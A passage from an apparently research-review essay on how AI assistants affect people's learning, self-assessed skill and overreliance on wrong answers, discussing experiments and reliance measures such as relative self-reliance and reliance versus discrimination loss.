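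Explanations from a chatbot can teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people who studied mathematics. Those who got help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent for those who got no help.

People who asked for explanations also did better than others within the same experiment. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, those who mainly wanted answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, and those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent. In Shen and Tamkin's study, developers who left the coding or debugging to the assistant averaged less than 40 per cent on the quiz. Those who asked for explanations along with the code, questioned the assistant about it afterwards, or asked only about concepts averaged at least 65 per cent.

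This doesn't prove that asking for explanations protects a person's skill, because people chose for themselves what to ask. Those who wanted only answers may have cared less or been weaker to begin with. Liu and colleagues reply that their groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest was three easy problems, and results from another group in the same data suggest that it missed something important. The 37 people who said they had not used the assistant had practised much as the controls did, yet they solved 89 per cent of the final problems, against 77 per cent for the controls. Not using the assistant can't have taught them fractions, so unless the difference is chance, people who ignore an available answer must be more able or more determined than average. People who take the answer are then probably less able or less determined, which would explain part of their low score.

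The groups are often very small as well. Shen and Tamkin sorted their developers into six patterns of use, with two to seven people in each. Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort students' chat logs by whether ChatGPT worked with the student or did the work for them. The second category included 32 per cent of users in the July version but only 9 per cent, or about six students, in the October version, which has many more "mixed" users.

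Only an experiment that randomly assigns people to get answers or explanations can show whether that difference affects how well they later do on their own. The Turkish experiment came close, but GPT Tutor was both more accurate and less likely to give answers than the assistant it was compared with, so either difference could have affected the results.

#### Practice time

People who get an answer from an assistant miss the practice of working it out, but they save time they could spend studying. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students had little reason to finish early because they had nowhere else to be. The groups with and without AI both spent about 33 minutes on the task, but students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching.

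The researchers suggest that this shift helped the students learn, but it amounted to less than two minutes each, which seems too little to explain a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. Good explanations from ChatGPT may have contributed more. Students with AI also enjoyed the task more, which may have helped them concentrate.

Students at home can stop when the essay is finished. Barcaui's ChatGPT users spent 2.6 hours less on their talks than the other students. When he adjusted for study time, the difference between the groups fell from 1.1 points out of ten to 0.65. This adjustment is only suggestive, because students who study longer may also be keener. But the two experiments are compatible if an assistant helps people learn more per minute and also leads them to study for less time. Contractor and Reyes say their result doesn't show that wider use of AI will raise learning overall.

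#### Facts, procedures and what people already know

An assistant might be better for learning facts than for learning procedures. Someone who asks what carbon capture is gets information she will need for the test, while someone who asks for 5/6 − 1/3 gets a number she won't need again and misses a chance to practise finding a common denominator. This would explain why the students at Middlebury gained while the developers and the people doing fractions lost.

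This explanation doesn't fit all the results. Barcaui's students were also learning a new subject, and they seem to have lost a great deal. The people solving logic puzzles were practising a procedure, and their accuracy did not suffer. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found slightly larger benefits for solving problems than for acquiring knowledge. This is the opposite of what the explanation predicts, though the difference was not significant.

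Prior ability may matter too. In the July version of Contractor and Reyes's paper, AI access raised test scores by only about 0.05 standard deviations among students with the lowest grades, and by 0.19 to 0.29 among the rest. The October version describes a study by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. People who know more may ask better questions or get more out of the replies. However, the developers in Shen and Tamkin's study scored lower with the assistant at every level of coding experience, though some of those groups were very small.

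#### Reasons to learn

If nothing depends on learning, taking the assistant's answer is a sensible way to finish a task. Liu and colleagues paid people the same however many problems they solved and did not warn them that the assistant would be taken away. Shen and Tamkin also paid a flat fee and told developers to work as fast as they could. In both studies, people who had the assistant did worse alone than people who had worked without it.

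Students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment knew that tests would follow, and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes. Wu and colleagues paid a bonus for each puzzle solved, including those in the final phase. Neither experiment found a loss of accuracy. A flat fee gives neither group much reason to try hard, but people in the control group who want to get a problem right still have to work it out.

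Warning people about the test may also matter, because someone who expects to work alone has a reason to practise. In their own fraction experiment, Maier and colleagues warned everyone who had an assistant. Researchers could easily repeat Liu and colleagues' experiment with a warning for half the participants and a reward for half, which would show whether the harm depends on how much participants want to learn.

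#### Immediate and delayed tests

The length of the delay alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Barcaui found a large loss after 45 days, while Contractor and Reyes found a smaller gain after a week. The July version of their paper also mentions two other experiments with delayed tests. One, on writing cover letters, found a gain of 0.41 standard deviations after a day, and the other, on changing computer code, found the same gain after a week.

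Testing people again later matters more for interpreting losses that appear immediately. People who have just got used to instant answers may give up on the next three problems but recover within a few hours. If that happened in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the assistant affected people's patience more than their skill. A person who missed the chance to learn how to multiply fractions, however, would still be unable to do it the next day. Liu and colleagues tested people only once, within minutes of removing the assistant, so their results fit either explanation.

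## Do people notice when an assistant has done the work for them?

Someone who realises that practising with an assistant has weakened her skills can do the next set of problems alone, but the Turkish pupils mostly did not realise this. Those who practised with GPT Base did worse on the exam than the control group, yet in a survey they did not report having learned less. Pupils with GPT Tutor rated their exam performance higher than control pupils rated theirs, although the two groups got about the same marks.

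### Overrating the assistant

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) compared people's scores with their own estimates of those scores. In the first of two experiments, 246 Americans solved 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT, which they had to message at least once per problem. On average they got 13.0 right and thought they had got 16.5. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who did the same problems without AI averaged 9.45.

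Perhaps the participants just hadn't tried very hard to judge themselves. In the second experiment, the researchers promised extra money for accurate estimates and recruited their own comparison group without AI:

| | Estimated score | Actual score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 17.1 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Difference | +3.5 | +3.6 | −0.1 |

The promise of money did not cure the overconfidence. But people without AI were just as overconfident, so the title of Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article about the research, goes too far. ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates by almost the same amount. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean. The researchers started with 250 people in each group and analysed 245 with ChatGPT but only 207 without it, mainly because they excluded people who had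 finished too quickly.)

In the first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues also asked people how many problems they could solve without AI. The average answer was 11.64 before about 40 minutes of work with ChatGPT and 11.61 afterward, so the session did not change people's opinion of their own ability. That opinion was probably too high already, since the earlier sample averaged only 9.45, but nobody tested these participants without ChatGPT.

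Participants overestimated ChatGPT's ability. After the session, they guessed on average that it would solve 17.7 of the problems on its own, but when the researchers ran it 100 times it averaged 13.65. (Some guesses must have been above 20, which is impossible, so 17.7 is only approximate.) Most participants do seem to have known that ChatGPT was doing the work, since about three-quarters of their messages were copies or near-copies of the problem text, and 59 per cent of participants described relying heavily on its answers.

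They also had little idea which of their answers were wrong. In the second experiment, metacognitive sensitivity averaged 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without it, where 0.5 is chance. People who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, so familiarity with the technology doesn't seem to help.

The Dunning-Kruger pattern largely disappeared when people used ChatGPT, according to a statistical model that tried to account for regression to the mean. Strong and weak performers score more alike when they take most of their answers from the same chatbot. Fernandes and colleagues note that using ChatGPT may have made people equally skilled at the task and equally unaware of how well they were doing.

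### Mistaking an explanation for understanding

People may find it harder to tell whether they could now give a clear explanation they have just read than to recognize where an answer they copied came from.

In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 people, mostly students at European universities, discussed an academic concept with a chatbot until they felt they understood it. They then rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher marked out of 3. Those with an ordinary chatbot rated themselves 4.65 and scored 1.90. Another group, whose chatbot asked them to explain each answer back in their own words, rated themselves 4.32 and scored 2.36.

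When both scales are converted to percentages, the ordinary chatbot's users rated their understanding at 91 per cent but scored 63 per cent, while those who explained the answers back rated theirs at 83 per cent and scored 79 per cent. These gaps are rough because self-ratings and marks use different units. With about 21 people per group, the differences in marks on this task could also be due to chance. On a harder task, a puzzle about weighing coins, the ordinary chatbot's users scored 1.40 out of 4.

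The experiment suggests that a student who feels she has understood a chatbot's explanation may still be unable to answer a question about it. It can't show that a chatbot makes people more overconfident than a textbook would, because no group worked without AI.

Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found something similar with search engines in *Searching for Explanations*. They had some people look up answers to questions such as how a zipper works, while others did not use the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated subjects, such as the weather, without help. The people who had searched rated themselves higher, even though their searches could not have taught them about those subjects. This happened even when the search had not turned up an answer, which suggests that the act of searching matters more than what people read.

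The effect has held up fairly well. Eliseev and Marsh replicated it in 2023, finding that people who had searched for explanations rated themselves higher than people who had only read the same explanations. Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, found that people who had used Google to answer general-knowledge questions expected to do better on a later test without it. Because they were predicting their unaided performance, this is stronger evidence of false confidence than a general rating of understanding.

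These experiments don't settle what happens with AI assistants. People using a search engine have to choose which pages to read, and may give themselves some credit for finding the answer. A chatbot replies in a conversation, which could make it easier for people to remember that the knowledge isn't their own.

### Misjudging the time saved

People also misjudge how much time an assistant saves, at least on small jobs. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people and 24 simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. In one experiment, some people predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and others did the tasks. The people predicting expected the chatbot to save an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but the measured saving was 7.5 seconds, which could easily be chance.

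People estimated fairly accurately how long the tasks took without the chatbot, but they expected them to take 43 seconds with it, when they actually took 86. More than half of that time was spent writing the prompt. The easiest tasks took ten seconds longer with the chatbot than without it.

Using the chatbot did not correct the mistake. In the third experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with the chatbot or alone, then let them choose whether to use it for two easy ones. Those who had started with the chatbot chose it 44.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.7 per cent for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that the tasks would be quicker without it. They rated their agreement on a seven-point scale, which shows that their beliefs moved in the wrong direction but not by how many seconds.

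In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that studies the abilities of AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks from software projects they already contributed to. METR randomly allowed or barred the use of AI for each task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers were allowed to use AI. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

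The finding of a slowdown is probably out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that METR started in August 2025. Tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4 per cent less for 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero. The true gain may well be larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR therefore calls the results very weak evidence about the size of the gain, though it thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before.

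Newer models have improved further. In a pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot had no group without AI, so it can't show how much time AI saves compared with working without it.

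It is unclear whether developers still misjudge their speed, because a survey alone can't show whether their estimates are right. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. That trial is the only study METR knows of that compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people.

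Misjudging speed is also different from misjudging skill. A developer who takes 19 per cent longer with AI may be as able as before, and could even be learning from it. Developers who learned Trio with an assistant knew less afterwards than the controls, though they were not significantly faster. A false belief about speed can still affect skill indirectly, because someone who wrongly thinks a chatbot saves her a minute on every small calculation will do fewer of them herself.

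### Cases where assistant users judged themselves better

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who could use only the rest of the internet. Both groups were overconfident, but those with language models were better calibrated.

Overconfidence can fall without anyone becoming a better judge of her own ability. Suppose a woman is 60 per cent sure of her answers and gets 20 per cent of them right. With a language model, she is 70 per cent sure and gets 50 per cent right. Her overconfidence has fallen from 40 points to 20 because her accuracy rose more than her confidence. She might still overestimate what she could do without the model, which this comparison didn't measure. The study was also small, with 57 participants.

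The fraction experiment by Maier and colleagues asked people to predict their scores on a six-question test without AI, and participants underestimated themselves on average. The control group got 0.93 more questions right than they had predicted, and those who had practised with the ordinary assistant got 0.53 more. Subtracting these gaps from the actual scores gives average predictions of about 3.0 for the control group and 3.2 for the assistant users.

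By this measure, the assistant users were slightly better calibrated, but about half of the improvement came from doing worse on the test. Bias did not differ significantly across the study's five groups. The difference between just these two groups, 0.4 questions, is barely significant (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.78), and it is weak evidence because five groups allow ten such comparisons. Metacognitive sensitivity was 0.70 with the assistant and 0.75 without it, and did not differ significantly between the groups either.

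Participants may have been modest because of the subject. Many adults remember being bad at fractions, while people doing logic problems have no school marks to discourage them. Participants also knew from the start that they would have to work alone, so they had a reason to notice what they couldn't do.

### Losing confidence instead

A system that answers in seconds can also make people doubt themselves. In *Answers at your fingertips*, Ferguson, McLean and Risko (2015) found that people with access to the internet were less willing to answer general-knowledge questions from memory. They gave fewer correct answers, though a larger share of the answers they gave were right. Yu and colleagues found a milder sign of the same self-doubt. On a seven-point scale of mental effort, people predicted that doing the simple tasks alone would rate 2.66, while people who had done them gave a rating of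 2.36.

Whether people become more or less sure of themselves may depend partly on how sure the assistant sounds. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence an AI system expressed. The effect lasted after the system was gone. An assistant that hedges could therefore make people less sure of themselves, whether or not they had reason to be.

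*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. According to Koch, people who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own abilities more actively evaluated and steered its output.

Surveys like this can show what people notice about their own work, such as that they no longer check the AI's summaries, which no test score would reveal. But the survey didn't measure whether anyone's thinking had become worse. Less effort may be sensible when the task is trivial or the AI is reliable. People may also misjudge their own effort, as the developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed.

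The survey also can't show what causes what. Workers who doubt themselves may be more inclined to accept what the AI produces, or months of accepting it may have given them reasons to doubt themselves. Or people with more expertise may be both more confident and better able to find mistakes. Researchers would have to follow the same workers over time or change their confidence experimentally to separate these explanations.

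### What false confidence costs

Misjudging one's own skill does harm when it affects what one does next. In *Evidence that judgments of learning are causally related to study choice*, Metcalfe and Finn (2008) arranged practice so that people knew two sets of word pairs equally well but felt less sure of one set. People chose to restudy that set. Similarly, a student who feels she has mastered conditional probability will probably move on, whether or not she has.

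Confidence can also make people pay less attention to signs that they are wrong. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (2020), Rollwage, Fleming and colleagues had people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, then showed them more dots before they gave a final answer. Brain recordings showed that after a confident first judgment, people took in further evidence for it but hardly any against it. If learners treat feedback the same way, it will help them least when they are confident but wrong, which is when they most need correcting.

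But that seems to depend on how clear the feedback is. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) gave people the right answers to general-knowledge questions they had got wrong, and people were more likely to correct the mistakes they had been sure of. The surprise of being wrong probably makes people pay attention. A correction like "No, the capital of Australia is Canberra" also can't be explained away as an ambiguous cloud of moving dots can.

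False confidence is less dangerous when people are later tested without the assistant. A pupil who overrates herself because of a chatbot will find out at the next exam, and may learn more from the shock than a pupil who expected to fail. An office worker who has an assistant draft every report may never be corrected, because her manager sees only the finished reports.

Overconfident people can also use AI too little. Koch cites a study by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju of 249 people, in which those who overestimated their competence tended to ignore AI advice they should have taken.

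### Does confidence rise, or does skill fall?

Koch argues that AI separates the quality of people's work from their ability. Before assistants, a novice's essay usually showed her inexperience, so she and her teacher could learn something about her ability from reading it. With an assistant, she can produce an excellent essay however little she knows. Koch calls this *metacognitive decoupling* and predicts that people will raise their opinion of themselves to match the quality of what they produce.

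The point about essays is convincing, but the prediction is only partly right. Web searchers and the pupils with GPT Tutor became more confident than their results justified. But people who solved logic problems with ChatGPT did not raise their estimate of what they could do alone, and people who practised fractions with an assistant predicted scores only about 0.2 questions higher than the controls did. The evidence that unrestricted assistants lower skill somewhat is stronger than the evidence that they make people think much more highly of themselves. The main problem seems to be that people's confidence stays the same when their skill falls or when they miss gains they would have made by working alone.

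The exceptions may depend partly on how easily people can tell whose work it was. Someone who pastes in a logic problem and copies the answer knows she didn't solve it. If she gets a series of hints instead, she does part of the work and may take too much credit for it. Ward's experiments don't fit this explanation well, because Google gave people complete answers and they still expected to do better without it. Researchers could test the idea by randomly giving people complete answers, explanations or hints, and asking them to predict their scores on a test without the assistant.

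## How is overreliance on wrong answers measured?

People who solved logic problems with ChatGPT had little idea which of their answers were wrong, which made it hard for them to catch its mistakes. To measure overreliance on wrong answers, researchers need to know what a person would have answered without the advice.

### Answer, advice, second answer

Most researchers borrow a method from studies of human advice. The *judge*, who makes the decision, answers a question, sees an answer from an *advisor*, and then keeps or changes her first answer. The researchers know the correct answers and make sure some of the advice is wrong.

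*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used this judge-advisor design with 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants classified each review alone, saw the answer from an AI system trained for the task, and then classified the review again.

People's answers about how much they rely on a system are a poor guide to what they do, although asking them is easier than observing their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice.

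Counting how often people's final answers match the advice would also be easier, but it can hide large differences. Suppose Ana and Ruth each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions with an assistant's advice. On 50 questions their first answer is the same as the assistant's (right on 40, wrong on 10), and they leave it alone. On 20 questions they are right and the assistant is wrong, and on 30 they are wrong and the assistant is right. They then do the following:

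| | Ana | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice (out of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Switched to right advice from a wrong answer (out of 30) | 24 | 30 |
| Final answers that match the advice (out of 100) | 86 | 86 |
| Final answers that are right (out of 100) | 72 | 84 |

Ana and Ruth both agree with the assistant 86 per cent of the time, but Ana gave up twelve right answers because of its advice, while Ruth gave up six.

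Looking only at the questions the assistant got wrong doesn't fully solve the problem. Ana ends up agreeing with 22 of its 30 wrong answers, but on ten of those questions she had made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

Schemmer and colleagues therefore use only the questions on which the person and the system first disagree. They calculate two numbers:

- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first answers that a person keeps when the advice is wrong. Ana's is 8/20 = 0.4.
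- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first answers that a person gives up when the advice is right. Ana's is 24/30 = 0.8.

Ruth scores 0.7 and 1.0. Always following the advice would give 0 and 1, and always ignoring it would give 1 and 0, so neither score means much alone.

Both numbers leave out cases where the assistant agrees with the user's first answer. If it confirms a mistake Ana has already made, she may become surer of it, but neither number will change. A perfectly sycophantic assistant, which agreed with every first answer, would give researchers no disagreements to count.

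### Relying too little

In the hotel-review experiment, the larger problem was that people ignored good advice. Participants who saw only the system's verdict had a relative self-reliance of 0.72 and a relative AI reliance of 0.30. When the system also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 0.39, and relative self-reliance did not change significantly.

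Someone who behaved like this on Ana's 100 questions would keep 14 of the 20 right answers but switch on only nine of the 30 wrong ones. That person would finish with 63 right answers, nine fewer than Ana, despite resisting wrong advice much better.

Overconfidence may be one cause. In these terms, people who overrated themselves in He, Kuiper and Gadiraju's study had low relative AI reliance. Koch also describes research by Ma and colleagues in which people with better-calibrated self-confidence made more sensible decisions about when to follow an AI system. So a test that counted only the wrong answers people accept could make an overconfident person look careful.

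### Following too often, or at the wrong times

Ana might give up right answers because she trusts the assistant too much in general, or because she can't tell its good advice from its bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two causes by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker.

They start with the *reliance level*, the share of disagreements in which a person follows the AI. Ana follows it in 12 + 24 = 36 of 50 disagreements, or 72 per cent. The assistant is right in 30 of them, so a person who could always tell who was right would follow it 60 per cent of the time. Ana's losses can then be worked out as follows:

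1. A person who always knew when to follow the assistant would get 40 + 20 + 30 = 90 questions right.
2. A person who followed it 36 times, like Ana, but chose those times as well as possible would take all 30 pieces of right advice and six pieces of wrong advice. She would get 84 right. The six questions she loses are the *reliance loss*, the cost of following too often.
3. Ana gets 72 right. The other 12 questions are her *discrimination loss*, the cost of following at the wrong times.

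Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the maximum number of right answers that combining the two sources could add. Always following the assistant would give 70 right answers, so combining the sources could add at most 20 more. Ana's reliance loss is 6/20 = 0.3 and her discrimination loss is 12/20 = 0.6. Ruth has the same reliance loss and no discrimination loss.

The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Suppose a warning makes Ana follow the assistant only 30 times, the ideal number, but she is no better at choosing when to follow it. If she cuts back evenly on right and wrong advice, she will follow 10 pieces of wrong advice and 20 of right advice, and finish with 70 right answers instead of 72, even though her level of reliance is now ideal.

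Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered Law School Admission Test questions with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explaining the advice had not improved people's scores, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made them rely on the system too much. People followed the advice more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their scores very little. Most of their loss came from misjudging which questions to accept advice on.

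The ideal in Ana's example is too demanding, because no one could identify every mistake from what is on the screen. Guo and colleagues used a similarly demanding ideal in their main analysis, but reached the same conclusions with a less demanding one.

Guo and colleagues also define overreliance differently from Schemmer and colleagues. Suppose an assistant is right nine times out of ten, a person is right half the time, and nothing suggests that the assistant is wrong this time. If she gives up her right answer for the assistant's wrong one, Schemmer and colleagues count that as overreliance, whereas Guo and colleagues do so only if she follows the assistant more often than a rational person would. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a survey of such measures, distinguishes three main views of appropriate reliance and finds little research on how valid each one is in different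 fields.

### "Cognitive surrender"

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) coined the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. The paper distinguishes it from *automation bias*, an older term for two kinds of error people make with automated tools. A nurse makes an error of commission by giving a wrong dose because software recommended it, and an error of omission by missing a dangerous drug combination because the software didn't flag it. Experiments in which an assistant always gives an answer can detect only errors of commission.

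Shaw and Nave ran three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, using seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people answer ten.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone, and 238 could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each question. For each question, hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. People with access could ask it as much as they liked, or not at all.

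Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of the assistant's right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. In a press article, *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender' to describe what happens*, Constantin (2026) reports that people accepted wrong answers 80 per cent of the time, but that figure covers only the questions on which they chose to ask. Of all the questions for which the assistant would have given a wrong answer, participants asked for it and followed it on about 42 per cent.

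The 80 per cent acceptance rate overstates how often the assistant misled people. The planted mistakes were ones that people often make without help, and participants did not give a first answer, so the study could not show which answers the advice changed. Those who worked alone got only 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with access to an assistant set to give wrong answers got 31.5 per cent right, a drop of 14.3 percentage points. They opened the optional chat on 53 per cent of questions. If the whole drop came from those questions, the wrong advice led to about 27 more wrong answers for every 100 questions on which they consulted it. So about a third of the wrong answers they accepted probably replaced right ones.

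When the assistant was right, people with access to it answered 71.0 per cent of the questions correctly. Averaging this with their accuracy when it was wrong gives about 51 per cent, some five points more than people who worked alone. But their confidence in their answers was nearly 12 points higher (77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3). People who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant were not significantly less confident.

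These results show that people often accept wrong answers, but not that they stop thinking when they do. Some may have partly checked the answer by reading the assistant's short explanation carefully, and found it convincing. Others may have thought of "ten cents" themselves before the assistant confirmed it, so they didn't need persuading. Shaw and Nave would count both groups as surrendering.

#### Finding out who was right

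People are more selective about which answers they accept when they have a reason to check them and find out afterwards whether they were right. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each question they answered correctly, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers they asked for, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of the right answers, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

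Other evidence suggests that feedback matters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right for some people and always wrong for others. The fifth conversation measured how much they had come to trust it.

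People who learned the correct answer after each conversation trusted the chatbot 67 per cent of the time if it had been right and 21 per cent if it had been wrong. When people got no feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong every time persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and one that had been right every time persuaded them 38 per cent of the time. Jones and colleagues treat these two chatbots as equally persuasive.

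In the first two experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question the person had felt especially unsure of, so she had little reason to keep her first answer. Still, people had four conversations with the chatbot without noticing that something was wrong. Outside a laboratory, someone who asks whether she can deduct a home office from her taxes may not learn for a year, if ever, that the answer was wrong.

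### What makes a wrong answer convincing?

An explanation could help people find mistakes, because a bad answer should come with bad reasons. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people and hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw prepared answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The table gives the share of answers that people agreed with:

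| What came with the answer | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

No single figure in the last column measures overreliance, because people did not first answer on their own and the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. The differences between rows are more informative, since the extras shown with each answer were randomly assigned. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources had the desired effect of making people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones.

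The sources were real and mostly accurate, so invented or irrelevant links might not help. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When the assistant was wrong, people who clicked answered 37 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 24 per cent for people who didn't, but those who click may be more careful anyway.

Contradictions in an explanation also seemed to reduce overreliance. People agreed with 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent explanations. For example, Theta's answer to one question was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers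 had not planned them, so something else about those questions may account for part of the difference.

Other experiments with explanations have had mixed results. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people shown explanations that included examples accepted more correct advice than people shown explanations based on features alone, but kept fewer of their own correct answers than people shown no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode 40.0 per cent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations often persuade people to accept good advice, but there is much less evidence that they help people recognise bad advice.

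*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 301 people in which, as Koch describes it, longer explanations made people more confident in an assistant's answers but no better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones. The fluent lecturer's delivery had a similar effect, making students feel they had learned more without raising their scores.

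The same research suggests a remedy, which is to match the type of explanation to the model's confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues did this, people's confidence in the model's answers matched its accuracy more closely and better separated right answers from wrong ones, as measured by the AUC. This can work only if the model's confidence is informative. If the model assigned high confidence to wrong answers, its explanations would make users confident in them too.

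### When the assistant is nearly always right

Overreliance will become harder to measure as assistants become more accurate, because users will meet fewer mistakes. Ana's assistant was wrong on 30 of 100 questions, and she was right on 20 of those. If it were wrong on only 2 in 100, and she was right on half of those, researchers would need 2,000 questions to get 20 such cases. If the assistant failed only on questions that almost everyone gets wrong, there might be none.

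Researchers usually get around this by showing participants far more mistakes than they would normally see. The hotel-review system was right 86 per cent of the time, but Schemmer and colleagues picked reviews so that participants saw it fail on half. Kim and colleagues and Shaw and Nave also used assistants that were wrong half the time. This could make overreliance look rarer than it is, because participants who notice so many errors may become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use. It could also make overreliance look more common, because those who don't notice may bring the trust they have learned from a much better assistant.

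Planted mistakes may also differ from the ones that accurate assistants make. Any careful reader can find a contradiction about the population of Brazil. If newer models make fewer mistakes like that, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that only an expert, or someone who looks up the source, can detect.

Following the assistant without checking also becomes more reasonable. Schemmer and colleagues cite the example of a person who is right half the time working with an automated system that is right 99 per cent of the time. If she can't recognise a pattern in its errors, she should always follow it. If Ruth overrides an assistant on ten of 100 questions and it is wrong on only two, at least eight of her changes will replace a right answer with a wrong one.

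The best design can also depend on how often the assistant is right. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people caught the most mistakes when they saw sources without an explanation. With an assistant that is right half the time, the results imply that people would get about 53 per cent of answers right with sources alone and 52 per cent with sources and an explanation. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would get about 69 and 74 per cent right. Explanations would still make people accept more of the assistant's mistakes, but those mistakes would be rare enough that the extra trust would raise the share of right answers. A hospital might still prefer sources alone if a single accepted mistake could kill someone.

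Some experiments can't show whether people add anything to the system's advice. Guo and colleagues found this problem in a study by Lai and Tan, also on fake hotel reviews, where the AI consistently outperformed the participants. Even an ideal decision-maker who saw both answers would have done only slightly better than one who always followed the AI.

Overreliance is harder to measure in an assistant that people already use, because the company can see the question and the reply but not what the user would have answered alone or whether she acted on the reply. The company could ask volunteers to write down their own answers first, but this might change their behaviour, since committing to an answer can make people think harder. Some designers use such prompts for that purpose. The company could also wait until mistakes are discovered and then ask the people who received them what they did,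 though many would no longer remember what they had believed before.

### Perfect reliance without learning

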